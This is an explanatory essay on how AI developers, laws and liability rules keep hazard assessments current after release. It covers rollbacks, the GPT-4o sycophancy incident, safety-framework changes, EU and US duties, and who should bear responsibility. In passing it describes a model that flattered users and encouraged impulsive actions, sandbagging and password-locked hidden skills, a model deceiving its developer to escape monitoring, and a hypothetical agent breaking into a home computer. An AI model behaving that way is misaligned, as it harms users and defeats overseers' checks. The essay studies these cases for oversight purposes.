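An AI model's capability score exists only after someone has run the test, whereas a factory vehicle's sensors produce data whenever it runs. The coding agent's indicator would have stayed green at 4% from 1 June until 15 June, while the true figure with the new scaffold was 15%. Developers could reduce this problem by giving each measurement an expiry date, after which the software marks the claim as unsupported until someone repeats the test. That would expose a missed check but would not have helped here, because the testers had finished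 a check on the morning of the day the scaffold appeared.

### Ways to limit a model after release

A developer that runs the model itself has several ways to reduce exposure while it repeats the analysis.

| Limit | What the developer does | Cost to those who depend on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks dangerous requests or answers | Some harmless work fails, often without a clear explanation. |
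| Access tiers | Reserves risky functions for users it has vetted | Users wait for approval and disclose more about themselves. Independent researchers may not qualify. |
| Reduced functions | Removes tools or lowers the token limit | Long or complex tasks no longer finish. |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | Users lose improvements, and prompts written for the newer version may stop working. |
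| Withdrawal | Stops offering the model | Every product built on it stops or has to switch to another model. |

These limits suit different problems. A filter works best when dangerous requests look different from harmless ones. In hacking they often look alike, because a criminal and a company's own security tester may type the same words. Access tiers handle that case better because they depend on who is asking, but a criminal can steal an approved user's account. Lowering the token limit is quick. The hacking results that McFadyen and colleagues analysed kept improving with longer attempts, so a limit of 5 million tokens would probably weaken an attacker, but it would also stop customers who use the agent for long programming jobs.

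Rolling back to the previous version helps only if the latest version introduced the danger. In the coding-agent case, the new scaffold came from outside the company and might improve the previous version just as much.

Withdrawing a model is the surest way to limit it, but doing so can also be dangerous. If a hospital uses the model to sort referrals, switching it off without warning could delay treatment, while a month's notice would leave the dangerous capability available for another month. A developer could avoid this choice by keeping the model running for a few vetted customers whose work doesn't involve the hazard, but only if it has built separate controls for them beforehand.

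Measure 4.2 of the EU Code applies when a developer can't show that a risk is acceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it soon won't be. The developer must then restrict the model, withdraw it, recall it or keep it off the market, "as necessary". It must also add safeguards, identify and analyse the risks again, and decide whether they are acceptable. The Code's examples of restrictions are changes to licences and usage rules, so developers can often keep a model on sale in a limited form if the limits make the risk acceptable. Measure 4.2 sets no deadline in days and doesn't require developers to notify customers.

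The EU's AI Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its further supply, and recalling it as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do both by switching the model off. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers for general-purpose models, which include recalls, apply from 2 August 2026.

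### Why none of this reaches downloaded weights

Each of these limits depends on a computer that the developer controls. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filter between the user and the model. Access tiers require accounts, but a downloaded copy runs without one. A rollback replaces the file on the developer's own server and leaves copies elsewhere unchanged. Withdrawal removes the official download page but not the copies people have already saved or posted on other sites.

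Changing the licence doesn't help much either. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permissions irrevocably to people who follow its terms. Even if a developer could revoke a model's licence, doing so would mainly affect companies that obey licences, and those are not the users the developer is most worried about.

A developer still has some influence over an open-weight model after release. Many people use such models through hosting companies, which could agree to add a filter or stop offering the model. The developer can publish a safer version, which some users will install if it is also better. The developer can also warn the likely victims and give them tools for detecting attacks. These measures can reduce the harm, although in the AI Act's terms the developer can only withdraw an open-weight model, not recall it.

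This makes the decision before publication much more important. A developer loses the option of holding the weights back as soon as it publishes them. If it holds them back at first, as the EU Code suggests, it can run the model on its own servers for several months, watch what people do with it, and publish the weights if it sees fewer surprises than it feared.

Developers can also try to remove the dangerous ability from the model itself, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Unlike a filter, this change is present in every copy of the model. Taking hacking material out of the training data raised the model's failure rate on the hacking test from 9.5% to 19%, but this cancelled only about a sixth of its gain over its predecessor. General programming skill may account for much of the remaining gain, and a developer can't remove that without ruining the product.

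Removing hacking skill from the model also makes it less useful to people who defend computer networks, and the developer can't switch the removal off for them as it could a filter. Someone with hacking data and enough computing power can fine-tune a copy to restore some of the lost skill, so the developer still needs a safety margin.

### How OpenAI extended its tests after the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model's responses *sycophantic*, meaning too focused on pleasing users. Besides flattering users, the responses confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company's tests had left out.

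The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

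Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they meant its tone and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh this vague unease against the good test results and user feedback, and it released the update.

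The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it mainly measured whether people liked the answers, and people like sycophantic answers. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems. The company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so in hazard-list terms OpenAI had a constraint but no indicator to show whether a model met it.

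OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Like the coding-agent company, OpenAI started with a quick partial limit and followed it with a more complete one. It could move this fast because it ran the model itself and still had a version that worked. Ordinary users could also see the fault, unlike the intrusion into the Medicare portal.

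OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the numbers looked good. By August it was also scoring GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training, according to the GPT-5 system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. This probably helped, but it makes the score less useful as a test, because the model may have learned to satisfy the scorer in ways that users would still find sycophantic. A separate test that wasn't used in training would be better evidence.

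The largest addition came in October, when OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) added two subjects to the standard safety tests for future models: emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. The company already tested for suicide and self-harm. It had learned from the April failure that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 750,000 people, based on the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had reported in the spring.

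OpenAI also ran the new tests on the model it had been offering since 15 August. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares that model with the version that replaced it on 3 October, scoring each by the share of its answers that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
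| Intent to self-harm (existing) | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Extremism (existing) | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The August model did far worse on the new subjects than on the one OpenAI was already testing, partly because OpenAI built the new tests from cases its existing models handled badly. The low scores therefore don't represent average conversations, and they exaggerate the October model's improvement. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable answers in difficult mental health conversations, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

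Running a new test on an old model is still worth copying, because it shows how long a hazard existed before anyone measured it. The addendum also shows why developers should repeat old tests after a change. The extremism score fell slightly, perhaps by chance, but the rate of false answers on a separate test of about 4,000 factual questions rose from 49% to 52%, which is probably too large a rise to be due to chance.

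### Telling an update from a relaxation

OpenAI's list got longer in 2025, but developers also remove entries and loosen limits. This is sometimes right, because obsolete entries distract people from the current ones. However, a company that weakens its rules under pressure can describe the change in the same words as one that is correcting a mistake.

The alarm at Bhopal is an extreme case, because the plant relaxed its limits while the evidence pointed to greater danger. With the refrigeration off, the old threshold no longer suited the warmer tank, and raising it may have looked like ordinary recalibration, but the chemical was no safer at higher temperatures. The plant was losing money, and Union Carbide had ordered cost cuts without considering the effect on safety. Leveson adds that an audit two years earlier had found many of the safety devices inoperable or inadequate, and that the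 company never made sure they were repaired. A similar accident the year before had killed one worker.

In the coding-agent example, the company also stops using its old limit of 10%, but first it adds a filter that passes tests with the stronger scaffold. The staff at Bhopal moved the limit because they had removed a safeguard. A reviewer can often tell these cases apart by asking what made the old limit unnecessary. The change is a relaxation if the only answer is that the system now exceeds the old limit.

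Denney and Pai suggest measuring the difference by continuing to judge a changed safeguard by its original standard. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along the runway using a camera and a neural network. If the network loses the centre line, a safeguard must switch the network off. In tests, the safeguard worked 24 times out of 32, or 75%. Suppose an airport wants to get aircraft off the runway faster and lets the network run longer before it is switched off. The new rule counts the late switch-offs as successes, but under the old rule the safeguard fails in 4 of the next 10 cases. Adding those 10 cases to the earlier results gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%.

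The four cases also show that faded or hidden runway markings are more common than expected. With both corrections, the estimated probability that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway rises by about half, from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. That is still in the "low" category, so the airport might accept it. If it then relaxes the emergency brake too, the probability reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the original, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway. Denney and Pai call this *practical drift*. The numbers are invented, but they show why a developer should compare the risk after each change with the original risk, not only with the risk after the previous change.

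Changes to safety frameworks are harder to judge, because developers often have no such number. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. Version 2, from 15 April 2025, dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle it by other means, including the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The update also added several research subjects, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests.

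Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that persuasion was not even among the new research subjects, and considered its inclusion one of the best features of the old version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but not much of a commitment, because it did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

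OpenAI's substitutes for the persuasion category are real safeguards, but none of them measures how persuasive a new model is. The old framework did, and it allowed OpenAI to release only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, so a higher rating could have blocked a release. That doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped the category for this reason, but OpenAI removed a limit its models were approaching and did not show that the danger had fallen. By the Bhopal standard, this looks more like a relaxation than an update. The old category measured how well a model could change people's minds, so it would probably not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o that OpenAI released ten days after dropping it.

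Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates to 22 September 2025. The two developers thus reached opposite conclusions about similar risks within about five months. The EU Code also names harmful manipulation as a risk that every signatory must assess, so a signatory that drops it from its own framework must still report on it to the AI Office. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate framework that explains how its practices align with the Code and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

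OpenAI's 2025 update also provides in advance for relaxing its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders would know that the requirements had been relaxed. However, a series of small increases can still cross a threshold despite the condition about overall risk, a weakness Wallace and colleagues also saw in comparing each open model with the last.

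Anthropic tightened some parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy and relaxed others when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now has to publish regular Risk Reports, but it dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that a model with inadequate safeguards has become less dangerous, so the changelog should record the dropped promise as a decision to accept more risk.

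## Who is obliged to keep the list current

Anthropic could drop its promise to stop training because the promise existed only in its own policy, but legal duties are harder to drop. No EU or US law requires AI developers to keep a hazard list under that name, but several require documents with much of the same information, such as risk assessments, safety frameworks and incident reports. Most of these duties fall on the company that trained the model, and someone who later finds a way to make the model more dangerous often has no such duty.

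### Developers in the EU

Under the *EU AI Act*, the *provider* of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to "keep up-to-date" their technical documentation and the information they give to companies that build on the model.

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under *Article 55*, the provider must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and mitigate its systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

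Article 55 covers risks from the use of a model as well as from its development and release, so one assessment before release is hardly enough, but it doesn't say how often to repeat the assessment. The six-monthly updates and other triggers come from the EU Code, a voluntary way to meet binding duties. Providers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. A signatory that skips an update has therefore not automatically broken the law, though it has lost its easiest way of showing that it complies.

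The Code also gives "without undue delay" a meaning in days.

| What the incident led to | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | Within 5 days |
| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Within 15 days |

The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. If the Medicare portal had been in the EU and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had five days to tell the AI Office. It took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency. But the five-day rule would not have shortened the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI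 found the breach.

The Act is also difficult to apply to incidents inside a company, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that an internal agent falls outside the definition, although the Commission has asked questions anyway.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers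 from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments in response, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The last question is nearly the same as whether the companies have updated their hazard lists.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The rules therefore apply to the oldest models last, even though those models' risk assessments have had the most time to go out of date.

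### Developers in the US

The binding US rules written specifically for frontier AI come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Mayer Brown, 2025).

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the statute doesn't require the justification to be sound. The rule would have covered OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 if it had existed then. OpenAI explained that decision without being required to.

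A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. It decides for itself which modifications are substantial, and its framework must describe how it decides. If an outsider publishes a better scaffold for an existing model, the developer has deployed nothing new, so it probably doesn't have to publish a new report.

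The old report may meanwhile have become wrong. The statute prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Suppose the coding-agent company were large enough for the law to apply. Its claim in March that the agent was poor at hacking would have been honest, but it might not be honest to repeat the claim after the testers measured 15%.

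California's law is more explicit than the AI Act about internal use. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The false police tip and the Medicare breach probably would not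 have qualified. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the New York act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also leaves out the independent audits that earlier drafts required. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

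Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. This may be the most important difference for a hazard list, because the department might be able to clarify reporting duties as the technology changes without a new statute.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and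 announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This fits the incidents of 2026 well, so the companies have at least added a hazard that their earlier lists handled badly. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor had not yet examined any models.

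These arrangements may change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could include the reporting duties in California and New York.

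### People who modify a model

The AI Act does not settle when someone who changes another company's model becomes responsible for the result. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) fill this gap. The modifier becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the core test. Because this is hard to judge, the Commission offers a number as an indication. Let *C* be the compute used to train the original model and *M* the compute used to modify it. The modifier becomes a provider if

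*M* / *C* > 1/3

A modifier must use more than a third of the model's original training compute to become a provider. This threshold is very high, since fine-tuning usually takes under 1%. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, while fine-tuning at 1% takes 3 × 10²³, about 33 times less.

The gap is just as wide in money. One estimate puts the compute used to train GPT-4 at $50 million. For a model that cost that much, the Commission's threshold of one third would be about $17 million. Wallace and colleagues assumed a well-funded attacker with a seven-figure budget, which is less than $10 million, so that attacker could spend it all on fine-tuning the model and still be below the threshold.

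Many modifiers do not know *C*, because developers often keep it secret. If they cannot estimate it either, the threshold they should use is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. As a result, two people could make the same change to a model and have different duties. Suppose a model was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a modifier uses 2.5% as much, or 7.5 × 10²⁴. That is far below the threshold of 10²⁶ that applies if the modifier knows the original figure, but above the threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ that applies if they neither know it nor can estimate it, in which case they become a provider.

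The Commission has good reason to set the compute threshold high, because thousands of people adapt models for harmless purposes and few of them could write a systemic risk assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". But compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a model has become. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes little compute, and in the experiments with password-locked models, a few good answers were often enough to recover a hidden skill. The Commission could argue that a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect meets the underlying test, but most modifiers will rely on the threshold.

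A scaffold does not count, however much it adds to what the model can do, because it changes no weights and so *M* is zero. The same is true of better prompts, more attempts and higher token limits. Most people who bring out new capabilities therefore take on no duties as model providers.

California's law has no equivalent of the one-third rule. It applies to those who train frontier models, and the compute it counts includes what a developer uses to fine-tune an earlier model. It is less clear how this affects an outsider who fine-tunes a frontier model. Writing a scaffold involves no training, so it creates no duty under California's law either.

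People who build on a model in the EU may still be providers of an *AI system*, the Act's term for a working product such as a chatbot or a tool for ranking job applicants. Their duties depend on what the system is for. Nobody may offer a system for a prohibited use. Providers of chatbots must ensure people know they are dealing with a machine. The duties most like hazard-list maintenance apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and some safety components of products. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the systems' lives, collect data on how they perform after sale, and correct, disable or withdraw any that no longer meet the requirements.

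Those duties have not started yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A general coding agent would probably not fall into either group.

The Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. If the scaffold published on 1 June in the coding-agent example was free and open source, the person who published it would therefore normally have no duties under the Act, and would not have to tell the company that its agent could now complete 15% of the exercises.

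### Businesses that use a model

A *deployer* is anyone who uses an AI system for professional purposes, such as a hospital that uses one to sort referrals. From December 2027, deployers of high-risk systems in the listed areas must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system has become dangerous, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents to the provider immediately. These reports would give developers some information that their own logs cannot contain.

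Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies must also assess how it affects people's fundamental rights. According to Uuk, they must update this assessment if relevant elements change during use. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

Deployers can also become providers without modifying the model. A company that starts using an ordinary office assistant to rank job applicants has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, so it takes on the provider's duties, even though *M* is zero and it may not have written any code. This rule fits general-purpose models better than the one-third rule because it depends on what people do with a system rather than on how much compute they spend. However, it covers only uses on the official list. If employees ask the assistant about their symptoms, that alone doesn't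 make anyone the provider of a medical device.

In the EU, national authorities enforce most rules on AI systems, while the AI Office deals directly with general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Digital Omnibus has since widened the AI Office's role. New York's law does not regulate deployers as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

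### Liability when someone is harmed

Regulators can act before anyone suffers harm, while liability law lets victims claim compensation afterwards. The risk of such claims gives companies a financial reason to keep their safeguards current even where no regulator requires it.

The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they need not show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to learn or acquire new features after release.

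A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, including the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Companies can therefore have to pay for damage that results from a missing update, even though the directive does not itself require them to issue updates.

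Suppose the coding-agent company released its agent after the directive took effect, ignored the 15% result and kept the old safeguards. In August the agent breaks into a home computer and deletes the family's photographs. The company could not escape liability merely because its safeguards had been adequate in March, since it controlled the agent and could have added the network filter in June.

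Manufacturers also have a defence if they can show that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts now consider knowledge during the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product, so a company that runs a model on its own servers cannot rely on what experts knew at release. Some member states may exclude the defence for certain products.

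Because the standard is objective, a company that never looked for new scaffolds could not plead ignorance of one that anyone could download. Liability law therefore gives companies a reason to look for new hazards. The EU Code's deadlines alone do not, because they start only when the developer becomes aware of the facts.

The directive has large gaps for AI models. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a company whose servers were attacked by an AI agent would have to rely on other law. It also does not cover free software supplied outside commercial activity. For commercial open-weight models, courts will have to decide how long the developer keeps control. A developer can publish a safer version, which suggests some control, but it cannot make anyone install it. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it counts as the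 manufacturer of the modified version. This rule, like the similar one for medical devices, does not cover people who modify a model for private use.

US liability is mostly a matter of state law. Many states recognise a *post-sale duty to warn*, which the American Law Institute summarised in 1998 in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Sellers must warn people after a sale if a reasonable person in their position would do so. Under the *Restatement*, this is the case when four conditions hold:

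- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume they are unaware of the risk.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A company that sells access to a model can meet these conditions easily because it has its customers' e-mail addresses, but the developer of an open-weight model does not know who has downloaded it. Warning customers may also fail to protect the people in danger. If criminals use an agent to break into computers, the owners of those computers need the warning, and the company usually can't tell in advance whose computers will be attacked.

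Sellers who have a duty to warn seldom have a duty to fix the product. Under the *Restatement*, sellers are liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall or if they began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. Courts have also not settled when an AI model counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI chatbot app as one for some claims in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, but other courts may disagree. SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability" on developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

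### Keeping the law's own lists current

The AI Act's own hazard lists can also go out of date. Every year, the Commission must assess whether to amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. Nobody can fine the Commission if it is late, but other EU institutions and member states can take it to court for failing to act.

The high-risk list is easier to change than the list of prohibitions. The Commission can add a high-risk use itself through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. But the new use must belong to one of the eight areas already in Annex III and be at least as risky as those on the list. Adding a new area or changing the prohibitions takes legislation. Requiring legislation makes sense for bans, which restrict people's freedom more than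 a duty to manage risks does. However, it also means that the Commission can respond quickly only to dangers in areas that legislators anticipated.

A 2026 amendment to the AI Act shows how long a new prohibition can take. AI tools had made it easy to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. In January the Commission opened an investigation under a different law into X over such images from its Grok tool. The AI Act did not yet ban systems that produce these images, and the Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not mention them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Parliament and the Council added the ban during the negotiations. They adopted the final text in June, and the ban took effect on 2 December. A second new ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

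The process took more than ten months from the start of the investigation. That is fast for EU legislation, and it was possible because a suitable bill was already under negotiation. Testers at the coding-agent company needed two weeks to notice and measure a new capability.

The bans may stay useful for longer than a list of forbidden techniques because they state the outcome to prevent and leave the means open, as Leveson and Thomas recommend for safety constraints. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that they cover systems intended to produce such material, and also systems for which this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers have not taken adequate precautions. Adequate precautions should match the state of the art. If users get round them, providers must take reasonable corrective measures,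 which depend partly on whether they released the system as open source. The provider's duty therefore changes without any amendment when safeguards improve or users find a new way round them.

Numbers in laws can also go out of date. As training methods improve, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations may match an older one that needed more, and California's law would not cover it. From January 2027 a state agency must review the law's definitions every year, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ by delegated act.

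### Who should bear the duty

Laws now place most of the work on the original developer, and there are good arguments for this. The developer has the weights, the training records and the best testers. If it runs the model itself, it also has logs from many customers and can limit all of them within a day. Economists who study accident law often recommend making whoever can prevent harm most cheaply liable for it. A full check of the coding agent costs up to $50,000. If 1,000 customers each repeated it, they would spend up to $50 million to learn roughly the same thing.

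The objection to leaving this to developers is that they know little about the settings in which people use their models. A developer cannot see that a hospital has begun to rely on its model for urgent referrals, and if it releases the weights, it loses the logs and the ability to intervene. A developer also has the most to lose from finding a problem. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several organisations complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

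Modifiers and deployers know the context because they choose the tools, write the scaffold and see who gets hurt when an answer is wrong. It also seems fair that whoever creates a danger should deal with it. If a company's scaffold turns a harmless model into an effective hacking tool, the developer's only fault is failing to predict it.

But most modifiers and deployers lack the means to keep a hazard list current. A clinic with ten employees can't test a model for hidden abilities, and it may never have seen the developer's list. Authorities would struggle to find people who fine-tune models at home. A strict duty could also lead careful people who now publish their scaffolds to keep them private, so developers would learn of them later.

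A smaller duty would avoid much of this. Companies that sell products built on a model could be required to tell its developer when they find a capability that the developer's documentation rules out. Reporting would take little more than an e-mail. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler, so part of the reporting system already exists. The duty would still not cover most hobbyists, and a company might hesitate to report a capability if the developer could respond by restricting the company's access.

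A public body can see incidents across companies, which no single company can. If several developers report similar incidents, it can warn the others before their models cause the same harm, and it has no product to sell. Governments have begun to build this oversight. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their models. The AI Office can now demand access to models for its own evaluations.

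But a regulator depends on others for most of its information. It learns of an incident only after the developer has found it, and voluntary testing lasts only as long as the developer agrees to it. Its staff may also be less skilled at elicitation than the developer's. If it approves a model and misses something, the developer may feel less responsible, which would repeat the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of AI agents.

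Their most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and something similar seems sensible here. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer is the best choice because nobody else can both test the model thoroughly and restrict it for every customer. Deployers would supply the context, and a public body would check the developer's work. With open weights, nobody can do both after release, so each company that hosts a copy has to take responsibility for the limits on that copy.
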